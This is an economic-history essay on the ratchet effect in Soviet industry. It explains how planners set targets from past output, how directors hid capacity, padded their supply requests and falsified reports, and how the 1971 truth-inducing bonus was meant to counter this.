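# The ratchet effect and truth-inducing bonus schemes in Soviet enterprise planning

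## How a Soviet enterprise got its plan, its supplies and its bonus

The ratchet effect is the loss of effort or honesty that results when good performance raises future targets. The best-known case comes from Soviet industry, where the state set factories a yearly output target and paid their managers a bonus for reaching it. A manager who did conspicuously well could expect a harder target the next year, so he had a reason to hold back and to keep quiet about how much his factory could produce. To counter this, the Soviet government introduced a new bonus formula in 1971 that was supposed to make an accurate forecast the most profitable one to submit. Economists call such a formula a truth-inducing bonus.

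The basic unit was the enterprise, a state-owned factory or firm run by a director who answered to an industrial ministry. The planners above it were chiefly Gosplan (the State Planning Committee), the ministries and the supply bodies. *Economic Innovation and Economic Management* (Granick, 1978) describes the state factories of the 1920s as seeking profit in something close to a market. Individual enterprises began to receive compulsory annual plans, with allocations of materials attached, only at the beginning of the 1930s.

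### One annual plan, down and up again

The Communist Party leadership first decided the large questions, such as which strategic goods to produce, how much of each to make, and how to split national income between investment and consumption. The central planners turned these decisions into minimum output figures for each ministry and ceilings on its materials, equipment, labor and money. Each ministry divided its share among its chief directorates, which each supervised a group of factories, and the chief directorates divided theirs among the enterprises. These preliminary numbers were called control figures.

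The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956) reconstructs the planning calendar for the early 1950s, in places from fragmentary evidence. Control figures usually reached the enterprise in March or April of the year before the plan year, sometimes as late as May. These figures were presumably still provisional, since the Politburo, the Party's top committee, usually approved the control figures in the summer, according to the encyclopedia entry *Control Figures*. Most directors started drafting their plans before the control figures arrived, using informal hints about the coming target.

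The enterprise's draft plan had seven parts, covering production, use of capacity, technical development, labor, materials, cost and finance. In 1954 the version for peat enterprises ran to 79 forms. Engineers first settled what the buildings and machines could physically produce, then the output, and then the labor, power and materials that output would require. The rest of the draft therefore depended on the initial statement of capacity.

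The draft was due at the chief directorate in June. Ministries reviewed the drafts over the summer and passed a combined plan to Gosplan around August. Gosplan could send that plan back for revision, and by 10 October it apparently had to put a complete national plan before the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. Once the Council ratified the plan, it was legally binding, down to the individual factory.

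In practice most ministries missed this timetable, finishing their detailed plans for 1954 in the second quarter of that year. Until its plan was final, a plant worked from what ministry officials told it unofficially and had no formal claim to wages or supplies. Planning for 1956 went better, and Moscow radio announced that every enterprise had its tasks before the year began. Even after a plan was final, the Council could raise a plant's target or change its mix of products in mid-year.

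The CIA thought the enterprise's own proposals counted for little, since superiors made the basic decisions and the final plan might bear little resemblance to the draft. According to the same study, an enterprise could usually win a lower target on only two grounds, lack of capacity and technical difficulties. The director knew more about both than anyone above him, so the enterprise had little influence over its plan except where its claims were hard to check. A lower target mattered because many enterprises missed their annual plan. Nikolai Bulganin, then head of the Soviet government, put the share that did so at 31 percent in 1951, 39 percent in 1952, 40 percent in 1953 and 36 percent in 1954.

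### Why materials came by allotment

In a market economy, a factory that runs short of steel can offer a higher price, which leads some other buyer to give up and some steelmaker to produce more. Soviet planners had deliberately given up this mechanism because they wanted the state's priorities, rather than buyers' ability to pay, to decide where steel went. Linz explains in *Material Balances* that when a good ran short, planners generally left its official price alone and cut the supply to low-priority users, most often the makers of consumer goods.

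What replaced the price was a piece of bookkeeping, the material balance. For each planned good, Gosplan tried to make the following hold for the coming year:

current production + inventories + imports = demand from other industries + household demand + exports

The left side came from the output plans of the producing enterprises. The largest term on the right came from norms, which were standard amounts of an input per unit of output. Kushnirsky, an economist who had worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute, describes the calculation for electricity in *Soviet Planning*. Every Gosplan department first submitted a projection of its industries' output. The electricity department then multiplied each projection by an average norm for power consumption, added up the results and compared the total with what the power stations could generate.

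Enterprises received the scarcest goods, called "funded" commodities, by voucher. Each enterprise listed its needs in its draft plan, its ministry collated the lists, the central planners approved quantities, and vouchers went to the ministries and then to the factories. The state severely punished any use of these goods for a purpose other than the approved one. Ministries distributed a second, less scarce group of goods among themselves, and enterprises could obtain minor items locally. In a 1965 reform, the state promised a gradual move to ordinary wholesale trade. Central allotment shrank for a while, and the annual plans of 1968–1970 covered about 2,700 products. Kushnirsky reports that by 1981 the number was back to about 4,000, almost the same as before the reform.

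A voucher gave an enterprise a claim to a quantity of goods, but the delivery still had to be arranged. Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, a study that draws on the Soviet archives, point out that central plans were highly aggregated and that most of the important targets were set in rubles. Suppliers and customers had to turn these targets into particular deliveries in a yearly round of bargaining, the "contracts campaign". Customers had to win over reluctant suppliers, who often extracted more than the official price, so money mattered more than the textbook account suggests. Suppliers still had the stronger position. Kushnirsky writes that purchasers accepted whatever terms suited the supplier, because they feared losing deliveries on which their own targets depended. Even at an important factory, the Stalin Motor Plant in Moscow, the director said that supply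 problems sometimes took up nine-tenths of his working day. Directors could protect themselves by asking for more supplies than they needed.

All this made an accurate forecast unusually valuable, even when it led to a lower target. In an invented example, a tire plant has a target of 120,000 truck tires, enough for 20,000 trucks with six wheels each, and the planners allot engines, axles and steel for 20,000 trucks. If the tire plant delivers only 108,000 tires, the truck plant can finish only 18,000 trucks, and 2,000 sets of engines and axles go unused. The farms and building sites expecting those trucks then miss their own targets. If the tire plant makes 132,000 tires instead, there are no engines for 2,000 more trucks, so the extra tires go into a warehouse, or at best to drivers who need a spare. Weitzman puts this asymmetry strongly in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976): for goods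 that other factories use up, too little can be a disaster, and too much is practically worthless.

### The bonus before 1971

*The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, describes the standard bonus as a fixed sum for reaching the target plus a reward for overfulfilment. A manager who missed the target got little or nothing. The bonus was not designed with forecasts in mind.

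As an invented example, suppose a director earns a salary of 200 rubles a month. He gets no bonus if output falls short of the target. If output reaches the target, he gets 60 rubles, plus 0.2 rubles for each unit above it. The table shows his bonus at several levels of output under three different targets.

| Units produced | Bonus if the target is 900 | Bonus if the target is 1,000 | Bonus if the target is 1,100 |
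|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 990 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| 1,050 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |

With a target of 1,000 units, raising output from 990 to 1,000 earns the director 60 rubles, while the next hundred units together earn only 20. He therefore has a strong incentive to reach the target but little reason to exceed it. A more troublesome effect is that a lower target brings a larger bonus for the same output and the same work. If the plant can make at most 1,050 units, the table's row for that output shows that the director earns nothing under a target of 1,100, 70 rubles under 1,000 and 90 under 900. He would probably gain more by persuading the planners to cut the target from 1,100 to 900 than by improving production.

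Granick finds that from 1940 to 1965 the bonus depended mainly on gross output, the value of everything the enterprise had produced, including unfinished goods, although in theory it depended on fulfilment of the whole plan. Directors also needed gross output to pay their workers, because the money available for wages depended on gross output per worker, and a director whose workers were badly paid would lose the good ones. The 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales revenue and profitability, and created a special bonus fund in each enterprise, financed from profits. The planners still set both the target and the bonus for meeting it, in consultation with the enterprise.

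The size of the bonus varied over the decades. Granick's series covers all managerial and professional staff in industry, not just directors. Bonuses made up 4 percent of their total earnings in heavy industry in the autumn of 1934 and 11 percent in industry as a whole in 1940. The share rose to two to three times the 1940 level during and just after the war, fell to 8.9 percent by 1964, and climbed to about 27.5 percent in 1973. Senior managers had more at stake than these averages suggest. In 1973 a third of the upper managers in one large group of enterprises in the Russian republic earned at least double their base salary. Linz puts the maximum bonus for meeting output targets at 60 percent of the monthly wage, but does not specify a year. For most of the period a missed target cost a manager a noticeable part of his income, though it can hardly have done so in the mid-1930s. In Granick's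 reading, the prospect of promotion or demotion drove directors in that decade.

### Two reasons to look weaker than one is

The director knew, at least roughly, what his plant could produce, but the planners did not, and they got much of their information from him. They could send in assessors, but that was expensive, and Weitzman doubts that it settled much, because there would still be bickering over standards and the planners would never be quite sure in advance what the right target was. Together, the planners' ignorance and the bonus table created two separate problems.

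Weitzman calls the first one static. It exists within a single year, even if the director expects to retire at the end of it. Before the year begins, he gains by persuading his superiors that output will probably be low, because a low target makes the bonus easier to earn. Once the target is fixed, he has no more reason to pretend and may as well produce whatever the bonus makes worth his while.

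The dynamic problem arises across years and distorts what the enterprise produces, whereas the first problem distorts what it reports. Planners used this year's performance as a starting point for next year's target, so a good result led to a higher target later. This gave the director a reason to produce less than he could, even after his target was settled. Weitzman notes that when the target was hopelessly high and the bonus was lost anyway, the director might be tempted to fail badly in the hope of an easier target next time.

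The many-year problem arises only when a director expects to stay long enough to face the consequences, and directors could not always expect this. In various branches of heavy industry in 1934 and 1936, between 25 and 34 percent of directors had been in their post for less than a year. A director who might leave within a year had little reason to worry about his successor's target. By 1962, more than half the directors of Leningrad's leading enterprises had apparently held their jobs for over fifteen years. Granick thinks the ratchet probably affected managers more after 1940 than before, partly because of longer tenure.

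Abolishing the target and paying a fixed rate for every unit produced would remove both problems, because a director would gain nothing by understating his capacity or by holding back. Weitzman accepts that this could work where nobody needs to coordinate anything. But Soviet planners had to allot engines to match the tires, and for that they needed a number before the year began. The target therefore had to stay, and the 1971 formula tried to solve the one-year problem by rewarding directors for choosing it honestly. When Weitzman analyzed the formula, he assumed that directors cared only about the present period. He left the dynamic problem aside because, he wrote, it "is very messy".

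## How targets rose with past output, and how managers hid capacity

Planners usually set an enterprise's target by adding a few percent to its output from the year before, a practice known in the Soviet Union as planning "from the achieved level". If planners wanted 3 percent growth from a pump factory that made 1,000 pumps this year, its next target would be 1,030. If the same factory had made 1,150, its next target would be about 1,185. Linz, in the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, writes that planners estimated an enterprise's capacity directly from its past performance, plus an allowance for higher productivity. They did not increase its materials to match, so a factory that had done well had to meet a higher target with much the same supplies.

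### Why planners relied on last year's output

Planners had few better figures than past output on which to base targets. Granick's opinion of Soviet ministries rose after he watched officials try to run fast-growing industries in Algeria. He thought a ministry of the early 1930s deserved some respect if it knew, within a month or two, the total tonnage its main plants had produced and how many people worked in them. Ministries could not get prompt and reasonably accurate figures on materials and direct costs. Granick was explaining why bonuses depended on gross output, but the same argument applies to targets.

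Planners who looked beyond last year's output to estimate capacity depended largely on what the director chose to tell them. According to Harrison (2003), in *Command and Collapse*, Soviet superiors could not handle the mass of detail themselves, so they relied on subordinates to select the information and add it up. Last year's output was harder to dispute. A director could complain that his lathes were worn out, but if his plant had made 1,000 pumps the year before, he could hardly claim that 1,000 was impossible.

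However, past output showed only the least that a factory could do. A director whose factory made 1,000 pumps but could have made 1,150 had revealed nothing about the other 150. The rule of basing targets on past output therefore worked well at first, but much less well once directors noticed it. Granick thinks they took some time to notice, because many accidental influences on each year's plan obscured its link with the previous year's result.

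### Berliner's interviews and the safety factor

Much of what Western economists knew about how directors responded came from people who had left the Soviet Union. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner spent seven months among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons, and combined his interviews with published Soviet material. He was working for the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, a large research program with US Air Force funding. His informants knew the factories of the 1930s and 1940s.

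Harrison (2010), citing Berliner, reports in *Forging Success* that a director whose monthly output fell even one percentage point short of target lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Directors therefore tried first to get a low target, and then to keep something in reserve, which Berliner called the safety factor. It could consist of spare machines, extra workers, a stock of materials or simply a target well below what the plant could produce. Directors had to keep these reserves secret because many were illegal, and planners who discovered them would have ordered the directors to use them.

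The safety factor protected the director against several risks. Steel arrived late, and the ministry might raise the target in the middle of the year. Even if planners had promised never to penalize a good result, a director with unreliable suppliers would have wanted spare steel and a few idle machines. Hidden reserves alone are therefore weak evidence of the ratchet effect, though they are often treated as proof of it. Stronger evidence would be a director who already had the materials to exceed his plan easily but chose to stop.

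The invented bonus used earlier, 60 rubles plus 0.2 rubles for each unit above target, shows why a manager might produce less than he could. Suppose his target is 1,000 units and his plant can make 1,150. He earns 90 rubles if he produces all 1,150 and 64 if he stops at 1,020. But the planners will set his next target 3 percent above whatever output he reports. If he reports 1,150, the new target is about 1,185, which his plant cannot reach, and he gets no bonus next year. If he reports 1,020, the new target is about 1,051, which he can reach, so by giving up 26 rubles this year he protects a bonus of at least 60 next year.

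Linz confirms that managers tended to avoid overfulfilling their targets even when they could. Some saved unused materials for a later plan or traded them to other enterprises for cash or favors. Others made extra goods but left them out of their reports, then kept them or sold them unofficially.

In Soviet archives that opened to researchers after 1991, Harrison found 16 cases in which a manager had falsely claimed to have fulfilled his plan and the file recorded the percentage claimed. The lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9. Harrison reads this as support for Weitzman's 1980 prediction that managers would aim for the target and no further. The pattern fits, but these managers had missed their plans and had another reason to stay close to 100, since an extravagant lie is easier to catch. The 16 cases therefore cannot establish how honest directors with spare capacity behaved.

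### Understating capacity and shifting output between periods

The most direct way to hide capacity was to leave machines, workers or land out of the accounts. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment that the plan did not include. A building-materials factory near Moscow did the same in 1953 with extra workers, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land in 1958. Each enterprise seemed more productive than it was because it divided its output by too few machines, workers or hectares. Harrison found few such cases in the files, and he suspects this is because the concealment usually worked. All the cases he found came to light because an insider reported the manager for other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism.

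Managers could also hide capacity legally, through new buildings and equipment. According to Linz, new capacity did not count as part of an enterprise until a state committee had certified it. Managers continually pressed for investment, and typically had another project underway by the time the committee certified the last one. The main risk to a manager was the higher target that came with certification, and the next project gave him some protection against it.

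Managers could also move output from one period to another. A director with more output than his target required could hold back finished goods and report them later, when he might be short, while one who was already short could count goods he had not yet made. Berliner's informants said that managers frequently "prolonged" the month in this way but rarely dared to invent a figure outright.

Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, shows how borrowed output could accumulate. On 31 August 1943 it reported that it had completed its August plan, but it did not actually do so until 15 September. On 30 September, 44 percent of that month's plan was still unfinished. The provincial party secretary knew about the shortfall and told the director to make it up by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3 percent fulfilment on 2 October but did not finish September's tanks until 15 October. The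 scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew that it had not earned the prize and began to grumble.

### Choosing easier products

Since most important targets were in rubles, a factory could also meet its plan by changing what it made. Planners valued output at fixed "plan prices", which did not match the work each product required. Harrison and Kim describe how producers moved toward goods with a high price for the effort required, which raised the value of output without changing any single price. New products gave managers even more freedom, because planners had no earlier price to use and set one from the costs the producer reported. Managers could inflate those costs and shift production toward the new model, whether or not it was any better.

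Harrison and Kim estimate the scale of hidden price increases by comparing official Soviet growth figures for 1951 to 1987 with CIA estimates meant to exclude them. For machinery, the official figure was 11.2 percent a year and the CIA's was 5.6. The gap was 2.8 percentage points for chemicals and only 0.1 for fuels. This pattern makes sense because a machine-tool factory, unlike a coal mine, can redesign its product every few years. The method is open to criticism, as Harrison and Kim acknowledge, and deliberate manipulation by managers may not explain the whole gap.

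Before the 1965 reform, managers could also exploit unfinished goods, which counted toward gross output. Kushnirsky reports that they gave a low figure for unfinished goods when drafting the plan and a high one when reporting the results. The low figure helped keep the target down, and the high one helped them reach it.

### What the archives show about false reports

The Russian word for inventing output was *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree against the practice, and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. Prosecutors charged 249 people in the first four months, and the courts convicted 242 of them and sentenced four to death. Harrison studied summaries of 59 of these trials, along with the files of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by Communist Party members. The averages in the table come from the cases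 whose files include a figure.

| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 59 | 88 |
| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25 percent | 22 percent |
| Average loss to the state | almost 125,000 rubles | nearly 1.7 million rubles |
| Average gain to those involved | nearly 80,000 rubles | more than 170,000 rubles |
| Average number of offenders | 3 | 5 |

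For comparison, the average public employee earned about 570 rubles a month in 1946. The private gains were mostly bonuses for plans that the enterprise had not fulfilled.

Some managers spent heavily to appear successful. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to ship the following spring, and the farms received 680,000 rubles. The farms had no potatoes in spring, so they "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. The records showed that the farms had met their plan and that the purchasing office had bought and sold 2,000 tons, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the cities of eastern Ukraine did not get their potatoes.

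Emigrants had generally told researchers that managers lied often but only a little, since large lies were too dangerous. The recorded frauds, which averaged more than a fifth of the plan, seem to contradict them. Harrison's explanation is that Moscow saw mainly the serious cases. He suggests that minor offenses outnumbered the recorded ones by at least a hundred to one. This guess is rough because it relies partly on the ratio of minor to major misconduct in surveys of scientists. But it is hard to believe that a country with tens of thousands of enterprises produced only 88 genuine cases in twenty years.

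Punishment was also much lighter in ordinary times than during the campaign of 1946–47. Four out of five party investigations ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and only about one in seven led anyone to consider prosecution. Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

These files are strong evidence that managers cared a great deal about reaching the target and that planners had trouble checking managers' reports, but much weaker evidence for the ratchet. Most of these managers claimed to have produced more than they had, whereas the ratchet gives a manager reason to produce, or at least report, less than he could. Overstating output also made the next year's target harder to meet, because planners working from the achieved level would add their 3 percent to a total that included pumps never made. Managers who invented output were usually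 already struggling to meet the target, since those with spare capacity had no need to invent any.

### How strong was the ratchet?

Granick looked for the ratchet effect in figures for whole ministries in the early 1950s. He reasoned that if a good year led to a harder target, a ministry that had comfortably exceeded its plan should do less well against its plan the next year. A regression of each year's percentage of fulfilment on the previous year's should then give a negative coefficient. He found a significantly positive one, even after allowing for differences between individual years, which meant that ministries that did well one year tended to do well the next.

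This is evidence against a strong ratchet at the level of ministries, but it is not conclusive. Some ministries had better access to scarce materials year after year, which would produce a positive coefficient even if planners did raise targets after good results. Reported fulfilment is also a poor measure of how hard a plan was. Harrison and Kim argue that tighter plans normally led to more cheating, which hid the shortfalls. Most importantly, as Granick points out, Soviet complaints about the ratchet concerned individual enterprises, for which he had no statistics. He still thought the ratchet probably had a significant influence on enterprises between 1940 and 1965, mainly by leading managers to ease off once they were sure of meeting their output plan.

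Managers could ease off only if their plans were loose. Linz describes targets as typically high in relation to a factory's resources and capacity. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* rebuilt the output figures from physical quantities, and the results suggested that overall plan targets were seldom met. A factory that struggled to meet its plan had no spare capacity to hide. But a plan can be too ambitious for an industry as a whole and still give some plants easy targets. Granick thought there must have been many such plants. The ratchet would then have affected mainly the stronger plants, or those whose directors had bargained well.

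The rapid turnover of directors weakens the case for the ratchet most clearly in the 1930s. Of the heavy-industry directors who changed jobs between January 1934 and March 1937 and whose next post is known, 39 percent were demoted. Such turnover is a problem for the standard account because Berliner's informants were describing the 1930s as well as the 1940s. Some of the hidden reserves they remembered must have been protection against late deliveries and demotion. The ratchet fits the years after 1940 better, when directors stayed longer and demotion for failure became rare. Soviet economists also began to discuss the ratchet seriously in those years.

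Planners and ministries could also lower a target during the year. If they did so readily, a director would have less to fear from a good result, because he could get an impossible target reduced later. Harrison argues that cutting an unworkable plan was best for everyone, but that superiors sometimes found it hard to admit the mistake and tolerated false reports instead. In 1959 the city government of Chelyabinsk illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the smaller one properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for supposedly fulfilling it. This case does not show how often ministries made lawful cuts. Such cuts probably helped weak plants more than strong ones, because a director who had reached 115 percent the year before would have had trouble convincing anyone that he could not reach 110.

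The officials above a director had their own reasons to protect a plant in difficulty. They too had to report that plans were going smoothly, and party investigators often found that senior officials had known about a fraud. The provincial party secretary who helped the tank factory is one example. But protecting a weak plant could have made the ratchet worse for stronger ones. A ministry had its own total to meet, so if it took 50 pumps off one factory's target, it had to add them elsewhere, most naturally at a factory that had recently shown it could make more. Granick's regression could not have detected this shift, because the ministry's total would not have changed.

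The interviews cannot establish how large the effect was. Displaced persons were not a random sample of Soviet managers. Harrison also notes that emigrants often knew of the relevant events only at second hand, and that most interview studies reported impressions rather than data. What people admitted may have depended on the job they had held. Nearly all the emigrants Linz interviewed were familiar with falsified reports, except for the accountants. Interviews can show that managers understood how this year's output affected next year's target, and what tricks they had for dealing with it. Measuring how much output the country lost as a result would have required knowing what each factory could produce, which directors took care to hide.

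## How managers padded their requests for inputs

A director could also make his plan easier to meet by padding, which means asking for more steel, machines or workers than he expected to need. Linz points out that Soviet enterprises did not have to cover their expenses from their sales, so ordering too much steel did not threaten a factory's survival. But a manager who ordered too little could miss his target and lose his bonus.

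### From request to delivery

A director's production plan and his supply calculations each depended on the other. According to Kushnirsky, enterprises therefore began by guessing what they were likely to receive, and based both the draft plan and the request for inputs on that guess. Planners then changed the output targets and cut the requests to fit. Enterprises learned what they would actually get only after the plan period had begun, and had to adjust their production plans again.

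*The Wheels of A Command Economy* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2001) uses Soviet archives to trace the distribution of cars and trucks in the 1930s. Vehicles should have been easy to plan, because a handful of factories made them, the state never distributed more than 160,000 a year in this period, and a three-man committee under Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, decided who got them. Even so, Gosplan complained that the Ministry of Heavy Industry had asked for 40,000 vehicles, roughly everything the factories were due to make in the plan period, and then cut its request to 16,000. The Ministry of Agriculture had cut its request from 22,000 to 16,000. Gosplan could find no connection between these figures and the freight the ministries had to move.

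The table shows how much of its request the average customer was granted.

| Plan | Average share of request granted |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 15 percent |
| Third quarter of 1934 | 40 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 1934 | 51 percent |
| Second quarter of 1937 | 88 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 1937 | 47 percent |

Even a granted request did not guarantee delivery. In the first quarter of 1932, the final plan allocated 301 cars to customers, but the factories made only 242. The automobile industry's supply officials decided whose deliveries to cut. Large-scale industry, the sector they belonged to, received all 50 of its cars, while Leningrad got 6 of its 30.

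### The arithmetic of expected cuts

Suppose an enterprise needs 100 tons of steel and its director expects planners to cut his request by 20 percent. He asks for 125 tons, because 80 percent of 125 is 100. In general:

request = need ÷ (1 − expected cut)

After a few years, the planners notice that the factory manages on 80 percent of what it asks for. They now take off 20 percent for padding and then another 20 percent, as before, because steel is scarce. The factory gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of its request, a total cut of 36 percent. Once the director learns this, he asks for 156 tons to get the 100 he needs. If the planners repeat this reasoning, the cut rises to 49 percent and the request to 195 tons, though the factory still needs 100. A director who asks for exactly 100 tons when planners are cutting 36 percent gets only 64.

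Padding requests does not increase the supply of steel. If ten factories need 100 tons each, only 800 tons exist, and planners cut every request by the same percentage to match the supply, the factories still get 800 tons between them, however much they pad.

| Requests | Tons for the first factory | Tons for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten ask for 100 | 80 | 80 |
| All ten ask for 125 | 80 | 80 |
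| The first asks for 100, the others for 125 | 65 | 82 |
| The first asks for 156, the others for 125 | 98 | 78 |

If all ten directors returned to honest requests at the same time, none would lose anything. But a director who did so alone would lose 15 tons, and one who padded more than the rest would gain.

Directors padded their requests by different amounts, because they differed in how large a cut they expected and how much they dared to ask for. Planners therefore couldn't recover the true figures by dividing every request by the same number, as they could have if everyone had padded by 25 percent. A request for 156 tons might come from a factory that needs 100 and expects a cut of 36 percent, from one that needs 125 and expects a cut of 20 percent, or from an inexperienced director who needs all 156. If planners give each of them 100 tons, the first has enough, the second is a fifth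 short and the third is more than a third short. Even when planners can estimate the total need fairly well, they may have little idea how much each factory needs.

The head of the supply department at the Ministry of Heavy Industry complained in December 1937 that his staff could not really check orders, according to Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*. The minister was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their production plans for years on only 40 to 50 percent of the supplies they had requested. The supply department worked by trial and error. It would give 100 units to one chief directorate and 90 to another, then reverse the amounts the next quarter to see what happened. Its head admitted that he did this "on the basis of feel".

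The figure of 40 to 50 percent shows that the ministry could not have worked out its factories' needs from their requests. It does not prove that half of every request was padding, because factories also got materials from their own stocks and from other enterprises, and some of the plans they reported as fulfilled had not been.

Applicants had reasons to limit their requests. A large request risked being refused entirely, and Molotov told one applicant, "Good, we approve. But don't ask for many". Extra inputs could also bring extra work. In 1933 the Minister of Foreign Trade refused 20 trucks because they came with orders to supply remote areas near the Chinese border. He offered to give up 40 trucks if another organization would take over the job, and accepted the 20 only when threatened with prosecution for sabotage. However, a director whose modest request was granted in full could no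 longer blame a missed target on a lack of trucks, which was one of the most popular excuses.

By early 1937 customers were getting most of the vehicles they asked for. Production had risen from about 4,000 vehicles a quarter in early 1932 to 40,000, but Lazarev and Gregory doubt that this alone explains the change, since requests could have grown even faster. They argue that planners had settled each customer's basic share by late 1933 and changed it only slightly afterwards in normal times. Greatly inflated requests then had little point. The high success rate therefore suggests that requests had become predictable, but not necessarily honest.

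### Why managers did not return what they saved

Basing allotments on past ones discouraged excessive requests, but it also penalized enterprises that economized. In Kushnirsky's account, higher bodies could not check an enterprise's technical documents, so Gosplan took the previous year's actual consumption, made an obligatory reduction and approved the result as the new usage norm. Enterprises responded by setting their norms high enough to still be adequate after the reduction.

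In an invented example, a factory makes 1,000 pumps a year and uses 10 kilograms of metal for each. Its engineers find a way to use only 9. If the director reports the saving and planners cut 3 percent from the new figure, the norm becomes 8.73 kilograms, and the factory is 270 kilograms short over the year. If he reports that he still uses 10, the same percentage cut lowers the norm to 9.7, and he has 700 kilograms to spare. The ratchet thus applies to inputs as well, because a reported saving this year reduces next year's supplies. The director can avoid this reduction by wasting the extra metal, or by recording it as used and then storing or trading it.

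Managers also had to use allotments quickly. An authorization to buy a vehicle was valid only for the quarter in which it was issued. In early 1933 a civil aviation supply organization had permission to buy several vehicles, but a court froze its finances in March. The freeze lasted less than two weeks, but a new quarter had begun by the time it ended. The organization lost its place and waited another half year, even though aviation had one of the highest priorities.

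Officials could order an organization to give its spare equipment to another, even after delivery. In January 1933 the government ordered a large public transport company, SoiuzTrans, to give 63 trucks to the Ministry of Water Transport. Six months later the ministry had received none of them, because SoiuzTrans had hidden them in local organizations.

### Spare workers, barter and home-made parts

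Labor was harder to store than metal, but directors had little reason to manage with fewer workers. After the 1965 reform, some enterprises cut staff and raised the pay of those who remained. Kushnirsky reports that Party officials opposed the layoffs from the start. The Central Committee took control of the process and allowed only a few enterprises to experiment with it. A director who could neither dismiss people nor raise average pay gained little by admitting he had too many workers. The extra workers were also useful when late deliveries forced the factory to rush.

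Ministries joined managers in pressing for new buildings and equipment. In 1970 ministries and departments proposed more than a thousand large construction projects, and the authorities approved over 300. The country already had about 35,000 projects underway, roughly three times as many as it could build on schedule.

To get scarce inputs, enterprises used supply agents known as *tolkachi*, or "pushers". They chased late deliveries and looked for missing materials, often by semi-legal or illegal means, and relied heavily on personal contacts. Since buyers and sellers had to arrange most deliveries themselves, managers were tempted to deal with one another out of the planners' sight, as Belova (2001) notes in *Economic Crime and Punishment*.

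Much of this trade was barter. Kontorovich and Shlapentokh (1986), in *Organizational Innovation*, describe it as a market working inside the plan, which moved surplus inputs to factories that needed them. This corrected some of the planners' mistakes, but it also made padding more attractive, because a factory could trade scarce goods it could not use. In September 1934 Stalin's deputy, Lazar Kaganovich, wrote to him that people were buying trucks with grain. A truck that could carry a ton and a half cost about 65 tons of grain.

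Factories also made their own equipment and materials in case suppliers failed to deliver. In 1980, workshops in plants outside the machine-building industry held 44 percent of the country's machine tools, up from 41.4 percent in 1962. The Volga car plant, one of the most modern in the country, was making 40 million rubles' worth of machine tools a year for its own use. A shoe factory in Vinnitsa, in Ukraine, built its own machines and made its own glue.

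This independence left a good deal of equipment idle. Local units of one construction ministry each kept their own metalworking shop and used its equipment only 15 to 20 percent of the time. In the Kuibyshev region, about thirty units of the same ministry had 1,200 cars and trucks among them. A proposal to merge these fleets into a single trucking enterprise failed because the managers resisted it. Kontorovich and Shlapentokh think the managers were right, because a late truck could hold up a whole building site and a shared fleet would have been much less reliable. Figures like these are a better guide to hoarding than stocks of materials, because a warehouse may be full because its manager is careful or greedy, or because customers have not collected their goods.

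### What planners tried

The obvious remedy was to calculate each need independently. In the 1930s Gosplan pressed organizations that wanted trucks to justify the number. For example, if a site had to move 300 tons of gravel a day and a truck could move 30, it needed ten trucks. But this only shifted the dispute to how much gravel the site had to move, and even in 1940 there were no standard norms for trucks. The norms for materials described above had a different weakness, because they were based on consumption, which managers had learned to inflate.

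Inspection produced better information but took time and people. In the late 1960s Kushnirsky's institute sent teams to examine the production capacity of representative enterprises. He considers this more successful than a parallel attempt to invent a single index of how demanding a plan was, but he had thought the index hopeless from the start. Molotov and other leaders sometimes went to see for themselves, but the next request for vehicles would then begin by reminding them of what they had promised.

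Cutting every request by a similar percentage was simpler. In 1932 Gosplan proposed giving customers an average of 31 percent of the vehicles they had asked for, with fairly small differences between customers. Lazarev and Gregory suggest that Gosplan wanted to avoid complaints. But a uniform cut protects those who pad most, as the ten-factory example shows. Molotov's committee instead preserved the allotments of a few favored customers and gave some of the others only 1 or 2 percent of their requests.

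Priorities can make economic sense if planners choose them well. In *Non-Price Rationing of Intermediate Goods in Centrally Planned Economies*, Manove (1973) developed a method for choosing the best rule-of-thumb priorities for rationing scarce inputs whose prices do not reflect the shortage, and illustrated it with Soviet data. Suppose steel is short by 10 tons. Taking all 10 from a saucepan factory would reduce saucepan output, but taking them from a bearing factory might stop the tractor plants that depend on its bearings. Planners would do better to cut the saucepan factory first than to cut both equally. But they still have to know how much steel the bearing factory needs, and if they always fill its request first, its director has even more reason to pad it.

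The 1965 reform charged enterprises for their buildings, machines and stocks out of their profits, to make inputs expensive to hold. Kushnirsky thinks the charge could never have worked. Profitable enterprises often had large profits left after paying it, sometimes eight to ten times the charge, and had to give those profits to the state, so they paid the charge largely with money they would not have kept. Unprofitable enterprises felt the charge, but they received help from the state budget.

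These methods also left planners with many appeals. In 1935 officials in the Gorky region asked for their timber target to be lowered from 25 to 23 million cubic meters, citing a lack of horses and the difficulty of floating logs down the river. The head of Gosplan, the timber minister and other senior officials had to meet in Moscow to settle the matter. They kept the target but gave the region 50 more tractors. Markevich and Gregory estimate that planners received thousands of such appeals in that quarter, and could examine few of them so thoroughly. Other regions also learned from the extra tractors that complaining could get them more inputs.

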